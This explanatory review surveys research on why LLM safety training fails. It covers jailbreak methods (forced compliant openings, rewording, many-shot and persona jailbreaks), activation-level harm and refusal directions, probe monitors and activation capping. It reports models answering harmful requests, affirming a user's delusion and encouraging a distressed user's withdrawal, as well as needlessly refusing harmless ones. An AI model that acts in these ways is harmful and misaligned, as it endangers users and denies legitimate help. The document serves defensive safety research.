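The theorem tries to capture the part of this explanation that may not reduce to a conflict between objectives or a missing input. Preference data for DPO can include entire harmful answers marked as worse, so someone who inspected the data might say that it covers the later parts of harmful text. If Lyu and colleagues are right, training on those parts still has little effect, because the base model already predicts them so well. The weakness would then come from how gradient descent distributes its updates over an answer. A defender of the two-way account could reply that such pairs still contain no example of a refusal that follows a harmful beginning, and that this is the missing input. The existing experiments can't settle the matter because they all change the data. Settling it would take a comparison that kept the data fixed and gave the late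 tokens more weight in training.

Even where the newer account reduces to the older one, it is more specific. Nobody could have predicted from "safety training does not cover some inputs" that a base model becomes mostly safe when its reply is started with "I cannot", or that a harmful passage in the middle of a refusal can overturn it. The newer account may also explain why the encoding attack of 2023 needed an encoded answer to work well. If refusing is largely a tendency to start with certain English words, a reply in Base64 may not trigger it. This is speculation, but researchers could test it on an open model that decodes Base64 well.

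### Requests that need no forced opening

Many jailbreaks change only the request. The user wraps it in a story, spreads it over several turns or has another model reword it until a version works. The target model then generates a compliant opening itself, and training it to recover from harmful openings may not help. Zhang and colleagues tested an automated rewording attack on Gemma-2. It succeeded on 92% of requests against the ordinary model and 94% against the version with recovery training, although that version had done much better against forced openings.

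The results for Llama-2 are more favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training made the model more robust to reworded requests, though it also refused more harmless ones. The mid-refusal training of Lyu and colleagues cut the success rate of one rewording attack from 7.5% to 1.0%. But Llama-2 already resisted these attacks, so there was little room for improvement. For Llama-2, Lyu and colleagues also compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy given the same amount of plain refusal training.

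The single-token defence of Gu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the opening matters for disguised requests. Against an attack that hides the request inside an innocent-looking task, fixing the first token cut the success rate from 100% to 46% on Vicuna, from 96% to 38% on Qwen2.5 and from 78% to 40% on Gemma-2. This prevented about half of the failures. Fixing a full refusal phrase would presumably have prevented more, but it would also have made the model useless for harmless requests. The models that Ma and colleagues trained to write an explicit decision did worst on multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. When trained with the reward that checks only the label, Llama gave safe replies to 58.5% of these and Qwen to 75.2%.

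The account does not by itself explain why a model that begins with "I cannot" when given a plain request begins differently when given a disguised version. Whatever causes that difference happens while the model processes the request, before it writes anything. Every harmful answer has a first token, so a disguise must work by making a compliant first token likely, but this would be equally true if safety training had reached every position.

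## Harm recognition and refusal as separate steps

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations, just before the reply begins, controls refusal. Many researchers have since assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness. They have predicted whether a prompt is harmful from how far its activation extends along this direction.

If a single direction in a model's activations represents both harm and refusal, a jailbreak that prevents refusal must also prevent the model from representing the request as harmful. If the two have separate representations, a model could recognize the harm and answer anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that they are separate and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving harm recognition largely intact.

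### Two positions and four groups of prompts

Chat software surrounds each instruction with a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the prompt continues for a few tokens after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The activation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the full instruction can influence both positions. The tokens between them are the same for every prompt.

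They chose these positions because the models refused harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. The instructions had not changed, so at least part of the step that leads to refusal seems to happen at those tokens. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinserting the turn marker midway through a harmful answer brings refusals back.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so finding out what each position represents requires cases where they come apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected two kinds of mistake: harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. These were plain requests with no jailbreak wrapper. For comparison, they also collected refused harmful instructions and answered harmless ones, and computed the average activation of each group. They could then score a mistake with activation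 h as

s = cos(h, a) − cos(h, b)

where a is the average for refused harmful instructions and b is the average for answered harmless ones. The cosine similarity, cos, is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a toy model with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), a mistake at (0.8, 0.6) gets a score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it is slightly more like the refused harmful instructions.

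| Kind of mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, whether or not the model refused, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by refusal. The paper also covers neighbouring positions, including every template token after the instruction in Llama 2. The instruction's last token was the only position where, in every model, activations grouped by harmfulness both when the model accepted harmful instructions and when it refused harmless ones.

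Zhao and colleagues themselves raise another reading of the right-hand column. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, and the model might answer a harmful instruction because those activations represent it as harmless. Both readings predict the same groups, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues computed a *harm direction* from activations at the instruction's last token, subtracting the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They took a *refusal direction* from the end of the prompt, where activations separate refused requests from accepted ones. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees), so moving an activation along one direction hardly changes its position along the other.

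The harm direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. A single harm direction is therefore an average of several somewhat different ones, and may fit some kinds of harm poorly.

The two directions could have a low cosine similarity and still have the same function, because later layers could combine them into one signal. The first steering experiment gave no evidence against this. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless instructions made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. We would expect this result if the harm direction represents harm, since a model that recognizes harm tends to refuse, but also if both directions simply trigger refusal.

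### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm and producing a refusal lead to opposite replies. They rewrote each instruction as something that a user wants to do and added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly", an agreeable word, if the prompt could cause harm, and "No", which typically begins a refusal, if it could not. A direction that represents harm should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that triggers refusal words should push it towards "No".

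Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with a request to make a cake and one to make a bomb. The table shows the typical reply in each condition.

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction changed the answer in both rows, as a change in recognised harm should. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the correct "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a direction representing harm would do. Adding it to a harmless request generally left the answer at "No", but that result alone could not show whether the refusal direction had any effect, since the answer was already "No".

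Further evidence for the harm direction is that it also makes models refuse a plain harmless instruction. If it only made agreeable words more likely, it could explain the switch to "Certainly" but not this refusal. A change in how the model represents the request explains both.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harmfulness unchanged. Their test rules out a refusal direction that mainly signals harm, but it does not establish that adding the direction has no effect on harm recognition, because "No" in this task is both a verdict and a refusal-like word. If the direction simply makes "No" very likely, the model would give that answer whatever it represented about harm, so the answer would not show whether the representation had changed.

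In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader made the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it, so if the refusal direction produces "No" here, it may not represent refusal at all. Zhao replied that the name describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal, and that this may be shallower than a real decision to decline. Zhao expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", some replies would decline the whole request and others would still amount to "No". On this view, the refusal step that Arditi and colleagues found is largely a push towards certain opening words, which is also how the account of shallow safety alignment describes refusal.

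### Results in other models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeats the inversion test on two more models. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B, but the causal result held up only in Qwen. In a stricter comparison with a random direction of the same size, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them towards "safe" instead. The random direction serves as a control because any large enough push can disturb a model's answers.

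The same work compares what refusal depends on in four models. In OLMo, interventions linked harm to refusal. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the evidence for this link was only correlational. In a third model, refusal followed moral content more broadly, and in the fourth, it was unclear what refusal depended on. A separate recognition step may therefore be common but differ between models.

The difference between the harm and refusal directions has been easier to replicate than the causal result. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* finds a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers. *HARC* (2026) finds that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that, for attacks spread over several turns, directions from the instruction tokens separate harmful from harmless conversations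 better in most settings than directions from the end of the prompt. It also finds only weak similarity between harm directions and directions that track an attack's success.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal high

Zhao and colleagues then measured harm and refusal separately in jailbreak prompts. They use "belief" to mean the group of instructions that a prompt's activation most resembles at the relevant position. The refusal signal was generally low across jailbreak prompts, as it must be if the model is going to answer, but the harm signal remained high for some of them. In these cases, the model represented the request much as it represents an ordinary harmful one, but did not go on to refuse it.

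If a jailbreak lowers both the harm signal and the refusal signal, the disguise has probably worked at an earlier point, by changing how the model represents the request. The same measurements also showed models refusing harmless instructions that they represented as harmless. The two-way account explains little about these unnecessary refusals because it covers harmful requests that get through, whereas a separate refusal step can produce both kinds of error.

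If models often recognize harmful requests without refusing them, a developer could use that internal signal to cut off the answer. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, *Latent Guard*, that flags an instruction if its activation is closer to those of harmful instructions than to those of harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. On Qwen2, for prompts that use persuasion to get a harmful answer, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

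All of the persuasion prompts in this comparison were harmful and had succeeded against the model, so accuracy here means the share that each detector flagged, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Latent Guard also did particularly well when Zhao and colleagues tested it on harmless instructions that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not simply flagging everything. They describe it as competitive with Llama Guard 3 across all the techniques and better in some cases, so the gap on persuasion is an especially favourable result for Latent Guard.

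The 75% result implies that harm recognition often survives persuasion. For the other quarter of prompts, either the model did not represent the request as harmful or the detector was too crude to pick it up. The detector makes a fixed comparison with two averages, so it could miss a harm signal that takes a slightly different form, especially since harm directions vary by category. The result is therefore a rough lower limit on recognition and cannot show how often recognition failed.

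### What a forced opening changes

In the jailbreaks above, the attacker changes the prompt, which might also change the harm signal. A forced opening allows a cleaner comparison because the words the attacker supplies come after the prompt and cannot affect the model's activations on it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied this attack in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and checked the main pattern in models with 7 and 14 billion.

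Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests when it wrote its own opening, and 3 when the software forced it to begin with an affirmative one. Of the answers that were not refusals, 94% contained coherent harmful material. Kwon then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The probe's average probability was 0.975 on the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered and 0.055 on harmless requests. In the other three models, the averages for answered harmful requests were between 0.91 and 0.98.

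A monitor that uses this probe flagged every attacked harmful prompt and no harmless ones. Kwon notes that the attack does not change the activations the monitor uses, so the perfect score is just the probe's accuracy on ordinary, easy prompts. The monitor flagged 12% of harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The probe's average fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on harmful prompts phrased differently from those in the training set. Training it on a wider mix of harmful prompts made it more sensitive but raised false alarms on the dangerous-sounding questions from 12% to 64%. The monitor also has no special protection against attacks that change the prompt.

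The probe uses the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal, so it may be detecting that the model is about to refuse and have little to do with harm. SmolLM2 gives some evidence against that. It refuses only 63% of plain harmful prompts, while the other three models refuse nearly all of them, but the probe still separates its harmful and harmless prompts with an *AUC* of 0.990. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. If the 37% of harmful prompts that SmolLM2 answers scored the same as harmless ones, the AUC could not be much higher than 0.63 + 0.37/2, or about 0.82, so the probe must be using more than the coming refusal.

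The harm signal was already strong at the prompt, and Kwon tested whether adding more of it during the answer would restore refusal. With the forced opening in place, Kwon added the harm direction at the positions of the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 7% or less to 48% at one layer and 33% at another. Random directions of the same size gave average rates of 14% and 16%, though the rates for individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%. A repeat with a harm direction computed from separate prompts gave 42%, compared with 13% for random directions.

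The harm direction therefore has a real effect, but about a third to a half of the increase also appears with a direction unrelated to harm. At the layer where the harm direction worked best, it also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for random directions. Kwon describes it as an excellent signal to measure but only a partial, non-selective way to restore refusal. It can therefore be used in a monitor to detect harm, but developers cannot rely on it to restore refusal only where it is needed.

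A more drastic intervention shows why the random comparison is necessary. Kwon replaced the entire activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful prompts, and refusals returned to 100%. Replacing it with the average for *harmless* prompts had the same result. Any sufficiently large disturbance seems to override the effect of the forced answer, after which the model falls back on refusing. The first experiment alone would have looked like strong evidence that harm recognition restores refusal.

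Copying in activations from a model that was refusing worked better than adding the harm direction. It restored refusals to 74% on prompts not used to design the intervention, while a random control restored none. This fits the idea that what is missing is a refusal state that comes after harm recognition. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a full state contains much more information than one direction.

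The failure also occurs early in the answer. Adding the harm direction over only the first half of a short stretch of the answer restored refusal to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the very start alone restored only 9%. Qi and colleagues had found that the first few tokens matter most, and Kwon narrows this to an early window longer than one token.

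Kwon also blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the forced words, and refusals rose by 21 percentage points. In a base model with no safety training, the same block cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other words left it at 64%. A forced opening evidently works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text rather than a special weakness in the refusal mechanism. Lyu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for harmful passages inserted mid-refusal.

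Harm recognition still has some influence on whether the model refuses. Kwon weakened the forced opening until the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The harm score then predicted which requests it would refuse, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.72, while prompt length and the number of alarming words did not. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that the link from recognition to refusal exists but is too weak.

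### Does the harm direction measure harm?

All of this depends on the harm direction representing harm, and a 2026 result casts doubt on the usual way of finding it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to base models from 75 pretraining runs, mainly to find out how much their weaknesses differ. As a side check, they computed a harm direction for each at the position that Zhao and colleagues had used, the last token of the instruction. They then asked how much of each prompt's projection on that direction could be explained by the identity of the last token. Their measure is

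η² = (variance between groups) / (total variance)

where each group contains the prompts that end in the same token. If every prompt ending in a full stop projected to 2 and every prompt ending in a particular word projected to 8, η² would be 1, and the rest of the instruction would make no difference.

In 71 of the 75 runs, η² was between 0.97 and 0.99. In the other four, it was between 0.03 and 0.05. The likely reason is that the harmful and harmless prompts were punctuated differently. Of the harmful instructions that Chang and colleagues used to compute the direction, 84% ended in a word rather than a punctuation mark, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Subtracting one set's average from the other's captures whatever differs between them. In most of these models, the "harm direction" measured mainly how the sentence ended, so Chang and colleagues stopped using it as a comparison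 for the refusal direction.

The objection applies most strongly to the four groups of prompts. If harmful instructions tend to end in a word and harmless ones in a full stop, regardless of how the model responds, then activations at the instruction's last token would group by ending, and therefore by harmfulness, even in a model that did not recognise harm. At the end of the prompt, where every prompt has the same token, this effect would be weaker, and activations could group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse. The table of mistakes shows this pattern. Whether the endings produced it depends on how the prompts in each group ended. Repeating the analysis with the same final token on every instruction would test this directly.

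The same doubt applies to other results at this position. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that harmful and harmless activations in GPT-OSS are about five standard deviations apart at the instruction token. This separation would be impressive if the two sets of prompts ended alike, but a difference in their final punctuation would also produce it.

The reply inversion test is harder to explain by punctuation, because a direction that represented only punctuation should not make a model say that baking a cake could cause harm or that building a bomb could not. Both findings can be true of the same vector, since an average difference may contain a large component for the ending and a smaller one for harm. The large component would dominate the projections, while the smaller one would change the model's answers when someone adds the vector. The analysis of jailbreaks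 needs the projections to measure harm in individual prompts, but the vector's effect on behaviour would then be no evidence that they do.

Chang and colleagues controlled for prompt endings by subtracting the average projection for each last token, so that they compared only prompts with the same last token. In the 21 data recipes where the ending had dominated all three runs, projections on the harm direction still correlated at 0.74 between runs, similar to the correlation for the refusal direction. This suggests that the runs share some signal beyond punctuation, although nobody has established that the signal is harm. Before the correction, differences between two models' projections on the harm direction barely predicted which one would answer a jailbreak.

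It is uncertain how far the result carries over to the models in the 2025 work. The 75 runs trained small models, with one billion parameters each, and four did not show the effect, so it can vary between models trained in the same way. A bias towards endings could help or hurt Latent Guard, depending on how the persuasion prompts end. The bias could also have affected its good results on harmless instructions that were wrongly refused.

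The probe in the forced-opening study is less exposed to this effect because it uses the end of the whole prompt, but the effect is still present there. In many of their models, Chang and colleagues found that the instruction's last token explained between 19% and 57% of the variance in projections on the refusal direction at that position, and Kwon trained the probe on prompts from some of the same sources. The probe's AUC was above 0.99 on those sources, but 0.79 on harmful questions and harmless ones that sound harmful, which are much more alike in form. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how well the probe detects harm, and it is still well above chance.

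### Two ways for safety to fall short of ability

If recognition and refusal are separate steps, mismatched generalization covers two failures. The model may not recognize an unfamiliar request as harmful, or it may recognize the harm and still not refuse.

Work on translated requests offers some evidence of which failure occurs. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model. A probe could identify a text's language from the first layer's activations 99.6% of the time, but only 40% of the time at layer 11, where guessing would give 17%. By layer 18, accuracy was back to 96%. The middle layers, where the model detects harm, evidently represent content in a form that depends less on language. The model detected harm across the languages, though detection was about seven percentage points better in some cases.

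Refusal came later than harm recognition and varied more. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It also grew steeply with depth, from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* concludes that this separation is why a model can detect harm consistently but refuse unevenly. Adding the harm direction at a middle layer in a single pass had an effect that faded before the output, which also suggests that recognition does not automatically lead to refusal.

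*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) concludes that safety failures in languages with little training data occur because models represent harm but don't act on it. It computes a harm direction for each language, then tests separately whether projections onto it distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and whether adding or removing it changes refusal. Both tests are needed because a model may not use a signal that researchers can detect. The results apply to models that understand the language reasonably well, and the small models that Nguyen and colleagues tested often did not.

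Separating harm recognition from refusal changes which defences a developer should expect to work. If the model does not represent a disguised request as harmful, a monitor based on its activations will miss the request too, and the model needs to learn that this form of request can be harmful. If the model does represent the harm but complies anyway, such a monitor can work immediately, and training needs to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. The two-way account gives no way to predict which case applies to a given attack, so the newer account adds a testable prediction.

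Separating harm recognition from refusal does not decide between missing coverage and competing objectives, the two failure modes described in 2023, since either could lead a model to recognise harm and answer anyway. The forced-opening experiments look more like competing objectives, because the model recognised the harm but its tendency to continue the text overrode that recognition. Only a failure to recognise harm points fairly clearly to one of the two, missing coverage.

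Models plausibly learn to recognise harm during pretraining, from the enormous amount of text about dangerous and cruel things, and learn to refuse from a much smaller set of safety examples. Recognition would then generalise about as far as the model's other abilities, but refusal would not. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* covers only instruction-tuned models, and leaves open whether safety training teaches a deeper representation of harm or mostly a habit of refusing. One could test this explanation by measuring harm recognition in a base model, and then in copies whose safety training left out one language or encoding. If the copies still recognised harmful requests in the omitted language or encoding but did not refuse them, the gap in the safety data would be the cause of the failure to refuse.

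Until someone does this, the evidence that recognition and refusal are separate steps shows a break inside the model but not what in training caused it. Refusal may also depend on more than harm recognition. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) places refusal later in the process than the character the model is playing.

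## Refusal as a trait of the Assistant persona

If a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, recognition alone doesn't explain why models normally refuse. On one view, they refuse because of the character they are playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. The Assistant that users talk to is one of these characters, and declining harmful requests is one of its traits.

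The idea starts with pretraining. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent who is speaking and what that person would say, so it learns to simulate many *personas*, including real people, fictional characters, and the robots and chatbots in its training text. Chat software gives the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has it write the Assistant's lines. Post-training refines how the model represents the Assistant's knowledge, manner and preferences, but the Assistant is still a character the model simulates.

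Marks and colleagues credit this idea to work from 2022 to 2025 by Andreas, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Byrnes, and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises nostalgebraist's version as the claim that post-training never defines the Assistant coherently, so the model fills in the gaps with whatever patterns are in its training data.

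### What the model predicts about refusal

In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining gives the language model a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example acts as evidence, adding weight to the Assistants that would probably have given the trained reply and taking it from the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again.

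Suppose post-training leaves odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant refuses harmful requests rather than complying with everything. Now suppose a prompt contains n examples of the Assistant complying, each ten times as likely if the Assistant is the compliant sort. Then

odds of the compliant Assistant = (1/99) × 10ⁿ

*Many-shot jailbreaks* fill a prompt with examples of compliance. According to Marks and colleagues, they work because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with all requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, two examples might make the odds of this about even, and four might make them about 101 to 1.

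A context can also make the model play a different character. If refusal belongs to the Assistant, then a prompt that gets the model to play a ruthless criminal should remove it. The model should still represent the request as harmful, just as an author writing a villain still knows that the villain's acts are wrong. That would produce the pattern Zhao and colleagues found in some jailbreaks, with a high harm signal and a low refusal signal. Whether the model answers should depend on the new character, since a conscientious nurse might refuse a request that a criminal would answer.

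The persona account also explains forced openings. When a reply is made to begin compliantly, the model infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. Qi and colleagues explain the same behaviour without referring to characters, so forced openings don't favour either account.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about pairs of characters with opposing behaviours. The Assistant took on the behaviour of whichever character was more like an assistant, even in the first turn of a conversation. This is more distinctive support for the persona explanation, because it is hard to explain unless the model connects the Assistant with characters it has read about.

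### Locating the Assistant in a model's activations

To test the prediction about refusal, researchers need a way to measure which character a model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one in *The Assistant Axis* on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They drew up 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and ghost, and had Claude write five system prompts for each. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For the roles that a model managed to play, Lu and colleagues averaged its activations over all the tokens of the answers to get a *role vector*. They did the same for the default Assistant, using neutral system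 prompts or none. The *Assistant Axis* is then

v = a − m

where a is the average activation of the default Assistant and m is the mean of the vectors for fully played roles. This is the same subtraction of averages that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal, applied to characters.

Such a subtraction always yields some direction, whether or not the model organises its characters that way, but Lu and colleagues chose this one because of an earlier result. They had first run principal component analysis on the role vectors. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and it needs no label for the Assistant. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The roles' positions along it were almost identical across the models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale from 0 to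 1 between the most extreme roles, the default Assistant lay 0.03 from one end, while on the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end. The Assistant Axis had a cosine above 0.71 with this leading direction at the middle layer of each model. Similarity to the Assistant therefore seems to be the main way in which the models' characters differ.

Lu and colleagues also added the direction to the activations of two base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. This fits the claim that post-training builds the Assistant from helpful human characters already represented in the base model.

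The directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies.

### Persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested the models on 1,100 *persona jailbreaks*, each combining a harmful question with an instruction to play someone likely to answer it. The jailbreaks covered 44 categories of harm. They produced harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% for the questions alone.

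The gap is large, but it does not establish that the change of character caused it. One of the prompts tells the model to be an eco-extremist who promotes violence. This both evokes a new character and comes close to ordering the model to misbehave, so an explanation based on conflicting instructions predicts the same gap.

Steering helps separate the two because the prompt stays fixed. When Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis to the activations, harmful replies became significantly less common. Given the eco-extremist prompt and a question about disrupting polluting businesses, the unsteered Llama model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering in the opposite direction raised the rate of harmful replies slightly, though there was limited room for it to rise.

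However, refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. Most of the steered replies engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. So the axis does not directly control refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* finds that it is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen. Steering towards the Assistant makes replies more harmless in general, and refusal is one form this takes.

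It is also unclear how much a persona's specific traits matter. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a psychology experiment on favouritism between groups, each of the two personas tested sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. Perhaps any assigned role would do this, or perhaps only roles with certain traits would. Testing a persona with only a name would help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment did not include one.

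### Distance from the Assistant and later harm

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment that put the role and the harmful question in separate turns. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful question with no further pressure. They asked 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening turns, and compared the model's position on the axis in the first turn with its rate of harmful replies in the second.

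Distance from the Assistant was modestly correlated with later harm, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between opening turns.

Models near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant therefore makes harm possible, but whether harm follows depends largely on the character that replaces it, as the persona selection model predicts. A monitor that tracks only distance would flag a model playing an angel about as readily as one playing a demon.

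"Replaces" may be too strong a word for role-play, since a model told to be a janitor is still partly the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, to compare Gemma-3-4B answering as the Assistant, playing an assigned role and writing a story. After filtering, the Assistant shared 44 features with role-play at a middle layer, but only 7 with stories. At the middle and late layers, role-play personas kept some of the features that bring out Assistant-like behaviour, while story characters had none.

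That might explain why asking a model to play a role weakens safety without always removing it. The evidence is indirect, since Danilov and colleagues used emotional messages rather than harmful requests, but it suggests that asking for a story moves the model further from the Assistant persona than asking it to play a role.

### Activation capping

If models cause harm after leaving the Assistant's usual region, keeping them in it should help. Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that were fine already. Lu and colleagues instead set a floor on how far activations extend along the axis, a method they call *activation capping*:

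h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 3 and the projection is 1, the smaller of 1 − 3 and 0 is −2, and subtracting −2 times v raises the projection by 2, to 3. If the projection is 5, the smaller of 5 − 3 and 0 is 0, and the activation stays the same.

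Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, which is close to the default Assistant's average projection. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because one layer was not enough. Harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and scores did not drop on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

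The result is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour, because the prompts were the same with and without capping. The size of the effect may be somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors and picked the best using the same kinds of jailbreaks and tests. A 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of these attacks working, if the original rates were those above. Kwon's experiments on forced openings showed that a large push in an unrelated direction can restore some refusals, so a comparison with a random axis would better show how much of the benefit comes from the Assistant axis in particular.

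### Drift without an attacker

The persona account is most distinctive when applied to conversations where nobody is attacking the model. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. Lu and colleagues call this *persona drift*.

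Some conversations became harmful. One simulated user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. Llama, talking to a user in deep distress, eventually encouraged the user's withdrawal from life and missed the signs of an emergency. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with activation capping, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

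These are a few chosen cases with simulated users, but other work has similar findings. *AI Psychosis* (2026) finds that delusion-related language can increase over repeated exchanges with a model. Danilov and colleagues found that a user's strong emotion sometimes put the default Assistant into the theatrical, immersive state typical of role-play. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama shifted into it gradually over several turns.

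"Drift" suggests that a change builds up over the conversation, and the evidence for that is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience pulled them away. A conversation that becomes steadily more intense would then move the model steadily away from the Assistant, even if the model carried nothing over from earlier turns.

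*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) follows conversations with an adversary for about 100 turns. For much of the time after the first 30 or 40 turns, about half or more of the user's messages were safe, but the assistant's rate of safe replies stayed lower and fell further near the end. The latest message cannot explain this. The earlier turns may have established a harmful character, or, as Lyu and colleagues argue, the model may be continuing the kind of text already in its context. Safe-reply rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

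### Assigned characters that fade

If refusal is a trait of the Assistant persona, it should return when a model goes back to that persona after playing another character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight fictional personas, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue off at ten points and added test questions, to ask the same question early and late.

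At the start of the dialogue, models with a persona answered more unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the dialogue went on, the personas faded and the models refused more unsafe questions, approaching the refusal rate of the models without a persona. One Gemma model, playing a vampire, answered a violent question in character at first but flatly refused it after 102 rounds. By the end, the number of distinctive word patterns separating persona replies from ordinary ones had fallen by about 41%.

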